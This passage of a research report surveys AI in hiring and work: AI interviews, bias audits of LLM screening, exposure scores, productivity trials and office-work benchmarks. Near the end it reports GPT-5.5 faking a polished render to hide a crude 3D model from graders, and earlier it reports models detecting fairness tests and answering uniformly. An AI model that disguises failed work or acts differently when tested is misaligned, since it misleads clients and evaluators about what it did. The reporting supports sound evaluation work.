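At PSG, the median time from interview to offer decision was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it. These figures measure waiting time, and the recruiters may have spent only a few minutes on each case. Fradkin suggests that the delay occurs because recruiters can score their own interviews immediately, while the AI's interviews wait until someone is assigned to review them.

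Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage country such as the Philippines, and that an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03 depending on the supplier's price. They also assume a one-off cost of $10,000 for setting up the AI. At the lowest price, it would pay for itself after

10,000 / (2.48 − 1.30) ≈ 8,475 interviews.

At the highest price, the AI would never break even. In a high-wage country, where a human interview costs an estimated $6.37, the cheapest AI would break even after 1,972 interviews.

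These estimates leave out the extra time recruiters need to review interviews they did not hold. If that review cost half as much as a human interview, it would add $1.24 in the Philippines, more than cancelling the $1.18 saving. In a high-wage country, a saving of nearly $2 per interview would remain. Recruiters on micro1's platform avoid much of this work by reading the AI's report and rarely opening the video. That saves more time but gives the AI's ratings more influence over who gets shortlisted.

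None of these experiments measured changes in the number of recruiters. An employer could use the time saved to interview more applicants, or it could stop replacing recruiters who leave. The first option would suit PSG, which already tries to interview as many applicants as it can. In PSG's survey, 68 per cent of recruiters expected AI to have a major effect on them personally, and only 12 per cent expected its effect to be generally positive.

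### Beyond high-volume hiring

Call-centre jobs suit an AI interviewer unusually well, because thousands of people apply for similar work and the same questions are relevant to nearly all of them. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that Jabarian thinks current voice AI is best suited to structured, high-volume hiring. PSG's clients also needed a steady supply of staff, so its recruiters could make an offer to everyone who was good enough. An insurer with one vacancy will make one hire whoever holds the interviews, so it would benefit only from a better choice or a cheaper process. The evidence that AI led PSG to better individual hires is weak.

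For more specialised jobs, the candidate also has to decide whether to work for the employer. PSG's applicants asked the AI fewer questions than they asked human recruiters, and those who asked human recruiters more questions were less likely to get an offer. An experienced engineer with several offers may want to know who the manager is and why the last person left, and may withdraw if the interviewer cannot answer. After a discussion of the study, Fradkin's confidence in AI interviews rose from 20 to 75 per cent for call centres, but only from 1 to 5 per cent for jobs in general.

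The results from micro1 suggest that AI interviews could also help in junior technical jobs, where CVs contain little information. Aka and colleagues consider their estimates the upper end of what such interviews can achieve. People changing occupation, like the hotel receptionist, might benefit for a similar reason, but none of these experiments tested them separately.

Applicants can also use language models to prepare answers or, in a remote interview, to supply them during the conversation. If many do, interviews could become weaker evidence of ability, as cover letters have. Micro1's report includes an automated score meant to flag cheating. PSG had people who applied in person speak to the AI by phone at its offices, where reading answers from a second screen would be harder.

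## Audits of bias in automated screening

Software often scores or ranks job applications before a recruiter sees them, so two people with the same qualifications could have different chances because of the names on their CVs. Researchers test for this with a method that economists first used on human employers.

### How an audit works

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers invented applications that differ only in a marker such as the name, and compare callbacks. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers sent over 83,000 such applications to US employers, who were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. An audit of a language model works the same way, except that the model can score one CV under hundreds of names.

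A gap in scores does not translate directly into a gap in interviews. Suppose the insurer's model scores thousands of CVs twice, once under a white-sounding name and once under a Black-sounding one. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, but the average is 70 for the white names and 69 for the Black names. The effect of that one point depends on the minimum score the insurer sets for an interview:

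| Minimum score | Selected, white names | Selected, Black names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50.0% | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| 80 | 15.9% | 13.6% | 0.86 |
| 90 | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 |

US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a sign that a selection method disadvantages a group. This is a rule of thumb, and failing it does not settle a legal case. In the example, the same model passes at an employer that interviews half its applicants and fails at one that interviews about one in fifty. The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. If the insurer picks four of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from the other, a difference of one person lowers the ratio to 0.75.

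### Race and gender gaps in recent models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The models saw one candidate at a time and decided whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. It treated both candidates the same in the remaining pairs, so its interview offer rate was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, higher for white-named candidates.

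Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap between Black and white names. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, whereas ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear racial or gender gap. These results are weak evidence of steady progress towards neutrality, because the panel has only one model from 2023 and some recent models, such as GLM-5.1, still favoured Black names.

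Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect the cause is post-training, the later stage in which developers try, among other things, to correct biases, but they did not test this.

The newest models may have smaller gaps still. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points on a base of 56 per cent, and the confidence interval excludes gaps much above half a point. This is reassuring, but the hiring test used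 only 12 basic CVs.

The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their names. When the models ranked four people, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place. An employer could deal with this by ranking the list several times, shuffling it each time.

Models can also recognise a test. When given one CV under four names, they described the task as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time and always ranked the four equally. These ties do not necessarily mask a bias, since the models also tied CVs that differed only in a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on CVs of varying quality, which the models identified as a test only 2 per cent of the time in response to an open question.

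### Why audits disagree

Adding details to a prompt can produce a gap between groups of candidates in a model that otherwise appears fair. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and had them screen CVs under different names. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. They then added a company's name and location and a description of its culture to the prompt. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

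The three commercial models showed no gaps when they reasoned before answering, but gaps returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Deleting Meta's statements about diversity made little difference. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, so their results do not rule out similar gaps when an employer adds pages of its own material.

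Karvonen and Marks found a more reliable remedy than instructions. They measured how a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, differ on average between text about Black and white people, and between text about women and men. They then shifted the activations to the midpoint between the groups in each pair. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points with little loss of general ability in most models. The method requires access to the model's internals, which employers who use a commercial service rarely have.

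Results also depend on the model's task. Keita and colleagues had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions that varied gender and ethnic group. In every model, the estimates were 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for the male versions. A model that favours women for interviews could therefore still suggest lower pay for them. Some of the gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When the wording was otherwise identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

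Bias also varies with the type of job. Wang and Wu's *JobFair* (2024) audited ten models, all now old, and found that seven were biased against men in at least one industry. The bias was strongest in healthcare. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of the job advert can also trigger bias.

Some audits appear to conflict because they look at race and gender separately. A 2025 audit by An and colleagues, summarised in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, found that models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. In an earlier simulation by Wilson and Caliskan, described in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), discrimination was also worst for Black men. If Black women did well, this disadvantage might not show up in an average for all Black applicants.

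Averages can also miss effects on individuals. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million CV summaries by four models. The facts hardly changed with the candidate's name, but the praise and criticism did, mostly in extreme cases. In simulated hiring, these differences made decisions less stable without consistently favouring any group. A standard audit could therefore find no gap even though some applicants would have gained or lost an interview because of their name.

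### Models that prefer their own writing

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had language models rewrite the summary at the top of 2,245 CVs written before such models were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original. GPT-4o chose its own about 91 times in 100 after adjustment for measures of writing quality, a gap of 82 percentage points over the original. The gap for the other large models was 67 to 79 points. In simulated competitions for four interviews, candidates with a summary written by the screening model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than those with the original.

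This design probably exaggerates the effect on hiring, because the two summaries described the same person and the model had little but style to judge. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested newer models on more realistic applications. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of them scored the letters alongside the CVs. The largest preference of any model for its own letters was 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had none. For comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points when the models saw only their CVs.

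In the worst case, when weaker candidates used a favoured model and stronger ones did not, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their place. Letters from small models that run on a laptop scored lowest, which could hurt applicants who don't pay for a better model. But Pagan and colleagues did not test letters written by people, so an applicant who writes her own may still face the larger disadvantage that Xu and colleagues found.

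Instructing GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the summary reduced its bias from 82 to 61 points. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to 30. Replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have reduced it to 41. Much of the improvement from the vote may therefore come from making the choice more random.

Models can also favour applicants who sound enthusiastic about AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), most models marked down CVs that expressed professional caution about AI.

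### A public employment service in Barcelona

Audits with invented CVs test a model in isolation. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined what happened to real job seekers at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Staff searched for candidates on a commercial platform and chose a shortlist for the employer. The study reports no use of language models, but an employer could use one in a similar process.

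Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 93 per cent of men's, well above the four-fifths mark, and the difference was not significant. Shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job were less even:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
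| Pay of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gap was also wide in the 46 to 55 age group, where 13.3 per cent of men and 10.4 per cent of women reached a shortlist. The data include nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. The service may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records before the audit.

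Galdón-Clavell had no data on skills or experience, so some of these gaps may reflect differences in qualifications. The figures by pay also seem to leave out many records, because men's overall shortlisting rate, 11.89 per cent, is higher than their rate in any of the three pay bands. The audit also cannot separate the platform's influence from that of the staff, who could filter candidates by age and sex but left no record of whether they did. Results also depend on the year audited, since the gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, as shortlisting rates fell for everyone.

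### Human recruiters and final decisions

Few studies measure the bias of people and software on the same applicants. Avery and colleagues did so in an experiment with recorded interviews, and the AI gave women and minorities higher scores than recruiters did. Gao and colleagues tested models by copying the design of a field experiment in which human employers favoured white names by 1.6 percentage points. Most of the later models had the opposite bias, so replacing the employers with one of those models could reverse the bias instead of removing it. This comparison is less exact than the one by Avery and colleagues, because the models were tested on different vacancies from the employers' and in different years.

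An audit of a model cannot show who would get the job after a recruiter has reviewed its scores, because the recruiter might correct a bias, ignore the scores or follow them. *BiasLab* (2026) cites research by Wilson and Caliskan in which people who worked with a biased hiring tool mirrored its bias up to 90 per cent of the time. That figure is a maximum, but it is a reason not to assume that human review will correct the software. To measure the effect on hiring, an employer would have to assign applicants at random to screening with or without the model and follow both groups to the final decision.

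### Lawsuits and regulation

The main US case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In May 2025 the court provisionally let age discrimination claims proceed as a collective action, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 a federal judge also let claims under California law proceed (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

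On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse to let applicants sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that it only supplies software and made no hiring decisions, and that no evidence shows its AI scored the people who joined the collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing on the collective. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

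The European Union's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk. It requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring of the tools in use, among other things, but the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. New York City already requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but a study that Galdón-Clavell cites found that only 5 per cent of 391 employers had published one. The city's rule covers only the tool, so an employer could comply without checking how its recruiters use the scores.

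## Exposure scores and usage records

To find out which workers have lost work to AI, researchers first need to know whose work AI can do. Some rate the tasks in each occupation, and others count what people use chatbots for. Both methods rank office and computer work well above most manual work, but their results differ on much else, and neither method measures job loss.

### Rating tasks

One of the most widely used scores comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The researchers took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database, and sorted the tasks into three groups. A task is directly exposed if someone using ChatGPT could do it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. It is exposed with software if a language model alone would not save that much time but a program built on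 one could. All other tasks are unexposed. The three groups get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively.

Suppose the claims handler's job has 20 tasks. Six are directly exposed, such as drafting letters. Eight need extra software, such as checking a claim against the customer's records, and six are unexposed, such as inspecting a damaged car. The job's score is

(6 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 + 6 × 0) / 20 = 0.5.

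O\*NET marks some tasks as core to the occupation, and Eloundou and colleagues usually count these twice. If the core tasks are the six direct ones and four of those that need software, the score rises to 0.6.

The job in this example scores 0.5, even though a model could help with 14 of its 20 tasks. A job with ten directly exposed tasks and ten unexposed ones would get the same score. Tasks that need additional software count half because the software requires extra investment, and the results depend heavily on this weight. The average occupation scores 0.30, but it would score 0.14 if only direct exposure counted and 0.46 if both kinds counted fully.

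People and GPT-4 rated the tasks separately. They agreed 81 per cent of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but they would have agreed about 75 per cent of the time by chance, because each put only about 15 per cent of tasks in that group. They agreed 82 per cent of the time on whether a task was exposed at all, well above the 50 per cent or so expected by chance. The human raters knew language models well but mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. Barbers came out as fairly exposed, which Eloundou and colleagues attribute to not weighting tasks by their importance.

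### Counting conversations

An exposure score does not show whether anyone uses a model for the task. The Anthropic Economic Index tries to measure actual use by matching conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. In the first report, Anthropic found AI use in at least a quarter of tasks for about 36 per cent of occupations.

The index also sorts conversations by how people work with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task, such as a translation, with little further input, or only sends back corrections, such as asking for a more casual email. It counts as augmentation if the user and Claude work through the task together.

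In the first report, 57 per cent of conversations were augmentation. Automation had overtaken it by August 2025, but Anthropic found augmentation slightly ahead again that November, with 52 per cent of conversations, and in February 2026, with 53 per cent, according to the trade publication PPC Land. These figures are for Claude's consumer site. Automation was more common among businesses that build Claude into their own software, though its share there fell sharply in February, partly because workflows were classified differently.

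People may be delegating more to AI elsewhere, even though the share on the consumer site is nearly stable. In the newest release, from June, Anthropic (2026) reports that people increasingly give Claude long tasks to do by itself, often in Claude Code, its programming tool. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. As more work moves to such tools, the split within ordinary chats covers less of what people do with AI.

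Microsoft researchers have built a similar measure from conversations with Copilot, the company's assistant.

### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, combine exposure ratings with usage records in a measure they call observed exposure. They start with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as exposed, directly or with software, and keep those for which Claude's usage records show enough work-related use. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. They then average across each occupation's tasks, weighting each task by the time it takes.

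Suppose the claims handler spends equal time on all 20 tasks, and six of the 14 exposed tasks appear often enough in the usage records to count. If two of those six are automated and four are collaborative, observed exposure is (2 + 4 × 0.5)/20, or 0.2, compared with the rating of 0.5.

The gap between rated and observed exposure is often wider in the real data. Computer and mathematical occupations have a rating of 94 per cent but an observed exposure of 33 per cent. Among individual occupations, computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 per cent. Customer service representatives are second, and data entry keyers are at 67 per cent. About 30 per cent of US workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics.

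A low usage figure may mean that people do not use AI for the work, that they use another company's model, or that too few people do the job for its tasks to show up. Authorising drug refills, for example, has the highest possible exposure rating, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not observed Claude doing it. People may also use AI for a task without getting a good result. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude succeeded less often at tasks that would take a person longer, and that accounting for success rates changed its picture of occupations' exposure.

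### Who is exposed

In the ratings, exposure generally rises with the amount of preparation a job needs. These are the average scores from Eloundou and colleagues:

| Preparation needed | Example | Rated by people | Rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Dishwasher | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3–12 months | Bank teller | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1–2 years | Electrician | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 2–4 years | Graphic designer | 0.47 | 0.51 |
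| Over 4 years | Lawyer | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Median pay follows a similar pattern, rising from about $30,000 in the first group to just over $80,000 in the last. But exposure varies widely within groups. Customer service representatives are in the second group, yet they have the second-highest observed exposure of any occupation.

The human raters gave their highest scores to survey researchers, writers and interpreters. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed, and power-line installers and bus mechanics among the least. For broader groups, Euronews (2026) reports theoretical exposure of 91 per cent in management, 89 per cent in law, 62 per cent in sales and 60 per cent among healthcare practitioners.

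Massenkoff and McCrory used survey data from just before ChatGPT's release to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 per cent who had no observed exposure. The exposed group was older and earned 47 per cent more on average, and its share of women was 16 percentage points higher. In the exposed group, 17.4 per cent had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 per cent of the unexposed group. These groups are the two ends of the scale, so the difference in exposure between the average woman and the average man, for example, is smaller than this comparison might suggest.

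Women in exposed occupations may use AI less than men do. Anthropic began surveying Claude users in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 people's answers to their usage. Only 12 per cent of them were women. The share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. Usage records may therefore miss much of the work that women do, including work a model could do.

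The same survey asked people how much of their own work AI could do unaided. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 points lower than people in their first year did, often because they thought AI lacked judgement or knowledge of the context.

Which countries appear more exposed to AI depends on the measure. Scores based on occupations tend to be higher in rich countries, which have more office jobs. But Claude users in rich countries put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than users elsewhere did. One possible reason is that people with the same job title do different tasks in different countries. Another is that Claude users in poor countries are less typical of workers there.

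Most scores are calculated as if everyone in an occupation does the same tasks. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) instead uses British workers' own reports of how important each task is in their job. Two claims handlers can therefore get different scores if, for example, one mostly writes letters and the other mostly visits accident sites.

### Office work and robots

Earlier automation put workers with routine and repetitive tasks at most risk, according to research that Eloundou and colleagues review. Exposure to language models is lower in routine manual work, such as feeding a machine, but higher in routine office work, such as data entry. The main change in exposure is therefore from manual to mental work. Some office workers whose jobs were already vulnerable to ordinary software are now also exposed to language models.

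Robots still affect a different group of workers. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that the workers most exposed to them are more often male, less educated and lower paid, including drivers and warehouse workers. Robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but they are cost-competitive for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. A score that ignored cost would make the threat to warehouse workers look much more immediate than it is. Language models are far cheaper to try, but employers still have to pay for software, checking and training, and the ratings ignore those costs.

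### Whose use the records count

A better test of the ratings is whether they predict how much workers use AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 US adults, sampled to match the population, in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones the worker did and which they regularly used AI for. Exposure scores accounted for between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on which score was used.

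Clerical workers used AI less than their exposure scores would suggest, perhaps because of data privacy rules or limited technical skills. People with more autonomy at work often used it more. No task had a usage rate above 70 per cent, so even people who do nearly the same work differ in whether they use AI, and an occupation's score cannot reflect that difference.

Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and found correlations below 0.4 between every pair. One reason is that the software used to classify conversations usually has no information about the user's job. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4 per cent of workers. A lawyer who asks for help making a contract clearer can easily be counted as an editor. Anthropic's survey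 points to the same problem, because managers made up 23 per cent of respondents but management tasks accounted for only 4 per cent of Claude sessions.

Each company's users also differ from the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) notes that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of business ones, but 3.4 per cent of US employment. Food preparation workers account for 8.8 per cent of employment and 0.7 per cent of conversations.

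Yin and Ogut ran the same analysis of exposure and employment with ten sets of usage data. Replacing Claude's consumer data with its business data reversed the direction of the estimated effect. When they reweighted the data to match the mix of occupations in the US workforce, the estimate based on Claude shrank by 93 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, shrank by 42 per cent and remained statistically significant.

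Reweighting may correct too much. Cooks rarely use Claude partly because it can do little of their work, so some of the difference that Yin and Ogut remove reflects actual exposure. But a result is weak evidence about the workforce if it reverses when the researcher switches between two products from the same company.

### From tasks to jobs

The ratings from 2023 are also out of date. They count a task as directly exposed only if a text-based model could do it through a chat window, but current models can also read images, use other software and work on a task for hours. If every task that once needed special software were now directly exposed, the claims handler's score would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. Some tasks that were unexposed in 2023 will also have become exposed. Dominski and Lee (2025) had newer models rate the tasks again, so that scores could change as AI improved. The old ratings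 may still rank occupations sensibly, which is enough for many comparisons, but the 2023 percentages probably underestimate what AI can do now.

Researchers often divide occupations into five equal groups by exposure, but the groups can contain very different numbers of people. In the US payroll sample described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the most exposed fifth of occupations accounts for 38.3 per cent of employees and the least exposed fifth for 6.4 per cent.

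Even an accurate score would not show what happens to the job. Massenkoff and McCrory cite one argument that employment may fall only once AI can do something in every task, because until then a person is needed for the rest. Other research they cite finds that higher average exposure reduces demand for labour, but less so if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, since workers can then spend more time on the others. Two occupations that both score 0.5 could therefore fare differently. The scores also don't account for how customers respond to lower prices, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges.

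The automation label has a similar limit, because it describes a conversation and not a staffing decision. If a hotel manager asks Claude to translate a menu, this counts as automation whether she would otherwise have paid a translator or left the menu in English, but Claude has replaced paid work only in the first case. Augmentation can also reduce employment, if it saves so much time that an insurer does not replace the next claims handler who leaves.

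The automation label may still be useful. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that declines in young workers' employment are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly for automation, though they do not claim that AI caused the declines. Yet in Anthropic's survey, people who delegated more to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right that delegation makes them more valuable, or people who are enthusiastic about AI may delegate more.

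Interviews with employers give more direct evidence about staffing decisions. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI, which records of individual conversations would not show. The companies were all Anthropic's customers, so their experience may not be typical of other employers.

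## Experiments on whether AI replaces or assists workers

Exposure scores and usage records show where people could use AI or already do, but they don't measure how it affects their output. Some experiments measure that effect by giving AI to some workers and comparing them with colleagues who work without it. Others give AI a whole task and compare the result with a professional's. The two kinds of experiment can lead to different conclusions, because a tool that could never do a job alone may still help the people who do it.

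### Workers with and without AI

Two early studies shaped the view that AI helps novices most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that technical-support agents serving business customers resolved more problems per hour with an assistant built on GPT, and that agents with less skill or experience gained most. The assistant seems to have passed on what the best agents already did. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT helped people write faster and better, and less skilled writers again gained more. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

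A newer trial repeats only part of this pattern. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied human chat agents at Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. Two of the researchers work at Alibaba. The agents take over when a chatbot fails to solve a problem with a refund, exchange or late delivery, and they often handle several chats at once. Alibaba randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested a solution. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

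Agents with the assistant identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and got better ratings. But the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change significantly, so the service was apparently no better at solving problems. Fewer repeat contacts would have reduced the workload further, which matters for staffing.

Agents with low ratings before the trial gained the most. Among the top fifth of agents, the assistant lowered ratings and made customers more likely to return with the same problem. The tendency of high ratings to fall back towards the average doesn't explain this difference, because it would also affect the control group. When these agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from the chat and replied more slowly, perhaps because it disrupted how they handled several conversations at once. Even the top agents were fairly junior,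 so the trial is weak evidence about people with long experience. Alibaba built the assistant in 2023, and a better one might interrupt agents less.

Employers tend to hire people with similar schooling for the same job, so workplace trials can reveal little about how AI's effects vary with education. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani instead recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 online and gave them a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Participants did better with AI, and those with less education gained much more.

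In the experiment reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people who resembled early-career office workers studied a technical subject alone, using either ordinary materials or a language model. Those with the model did better on average. Skill at getting useful answers from the model and checking them best predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People without this skill gained little or did worse. The experiment did not assign the skill at random, so its apparent effect may partly reflect something else, such as patience. Giving people a map of the subject's main concepts made the results less unequal.

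Experts may benefit more from AI than novices where the work depends on asking the right question or noticing a wrong answer. Ni and colleagues cite two papers that warn of this, and another in which people sometimes did worse after using AI for tasks beyond its abilities. Novices should gain more if people mainly lack knowledge that AI can supply.

### Reports and spreadsheets

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of AI on whole office tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks that represent their work, 30 for each of 44 occupations. One task is to write a report on an insurance claim using two field investigators' reports and some images, and another is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, an expert then compares the model's work with a professional's,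 without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

The usual score is the share of tasks on which the model wins or ties. The best model in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 per cent, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 84.9 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50 per cent if any tasks were tied. If it tied on a fifth of tasks, for example, it would win 40 per cent and score 60 per cent.

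Current models would probably score higher than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives no win-or-tie rate against professionals, but it gives ratings from a version of the test in which a language model judges models against one another. GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-5.5 by 254 points, which on the usual scale for such ratings means the judge would prefer Sol's work about 81 per cent of the time. This comparison is less reliable than one by human experts.

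### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark consists of 240 commissioned projects that freelancers had completed on the platform Upwork. The projects took over 6,000 hours in total and were worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200.

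The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product, such as a 3D model of an engagement ring or a one-minute animated advert. Human graders, acting as a reasonable client would, compare it with what the freelancer delivered. The project counts as automated if the AI's version is at least as good.

At the launch in October 2025, the best AI agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects, or six of the 240. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent. Better test conditions explain some of the rise. The first models had one hour per project and little suitable software, whereas the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised their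 drafts. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in much the same conditions, apart from a larger budget to cover its higher price.

These scores are probably out of date too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9 per cent and Fable 5 scored 67.5 per cent, under slightly different conditions, on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. Design work of this kind makes up a good part of the Remote Labor Index.

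### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9 per cent of GDPval tasks and 6.3 per cent of the freelance projects. The standard is nearly the same in both tests, but the work is not:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Clients paid for them on Upwork |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, video, design, audio |
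| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Pass rule | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good as the freelancer's work |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two tests and attributes the gap to both the length of the projects and models' weakness at work that isn't text. The later results from the Center for AI Safety count against length, because models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The kind of output is therefore the likelier cause. A model can write a report directly, but to produce an animation it has to operate several programs and detect visual errors. Missing information is an unlikely cause, because both tests supply everything the task requires.

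A model can also hide a failure. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a convincing render of a bathroom, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file to see this. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 per cent of projects, nearly three times the rate from human graders.

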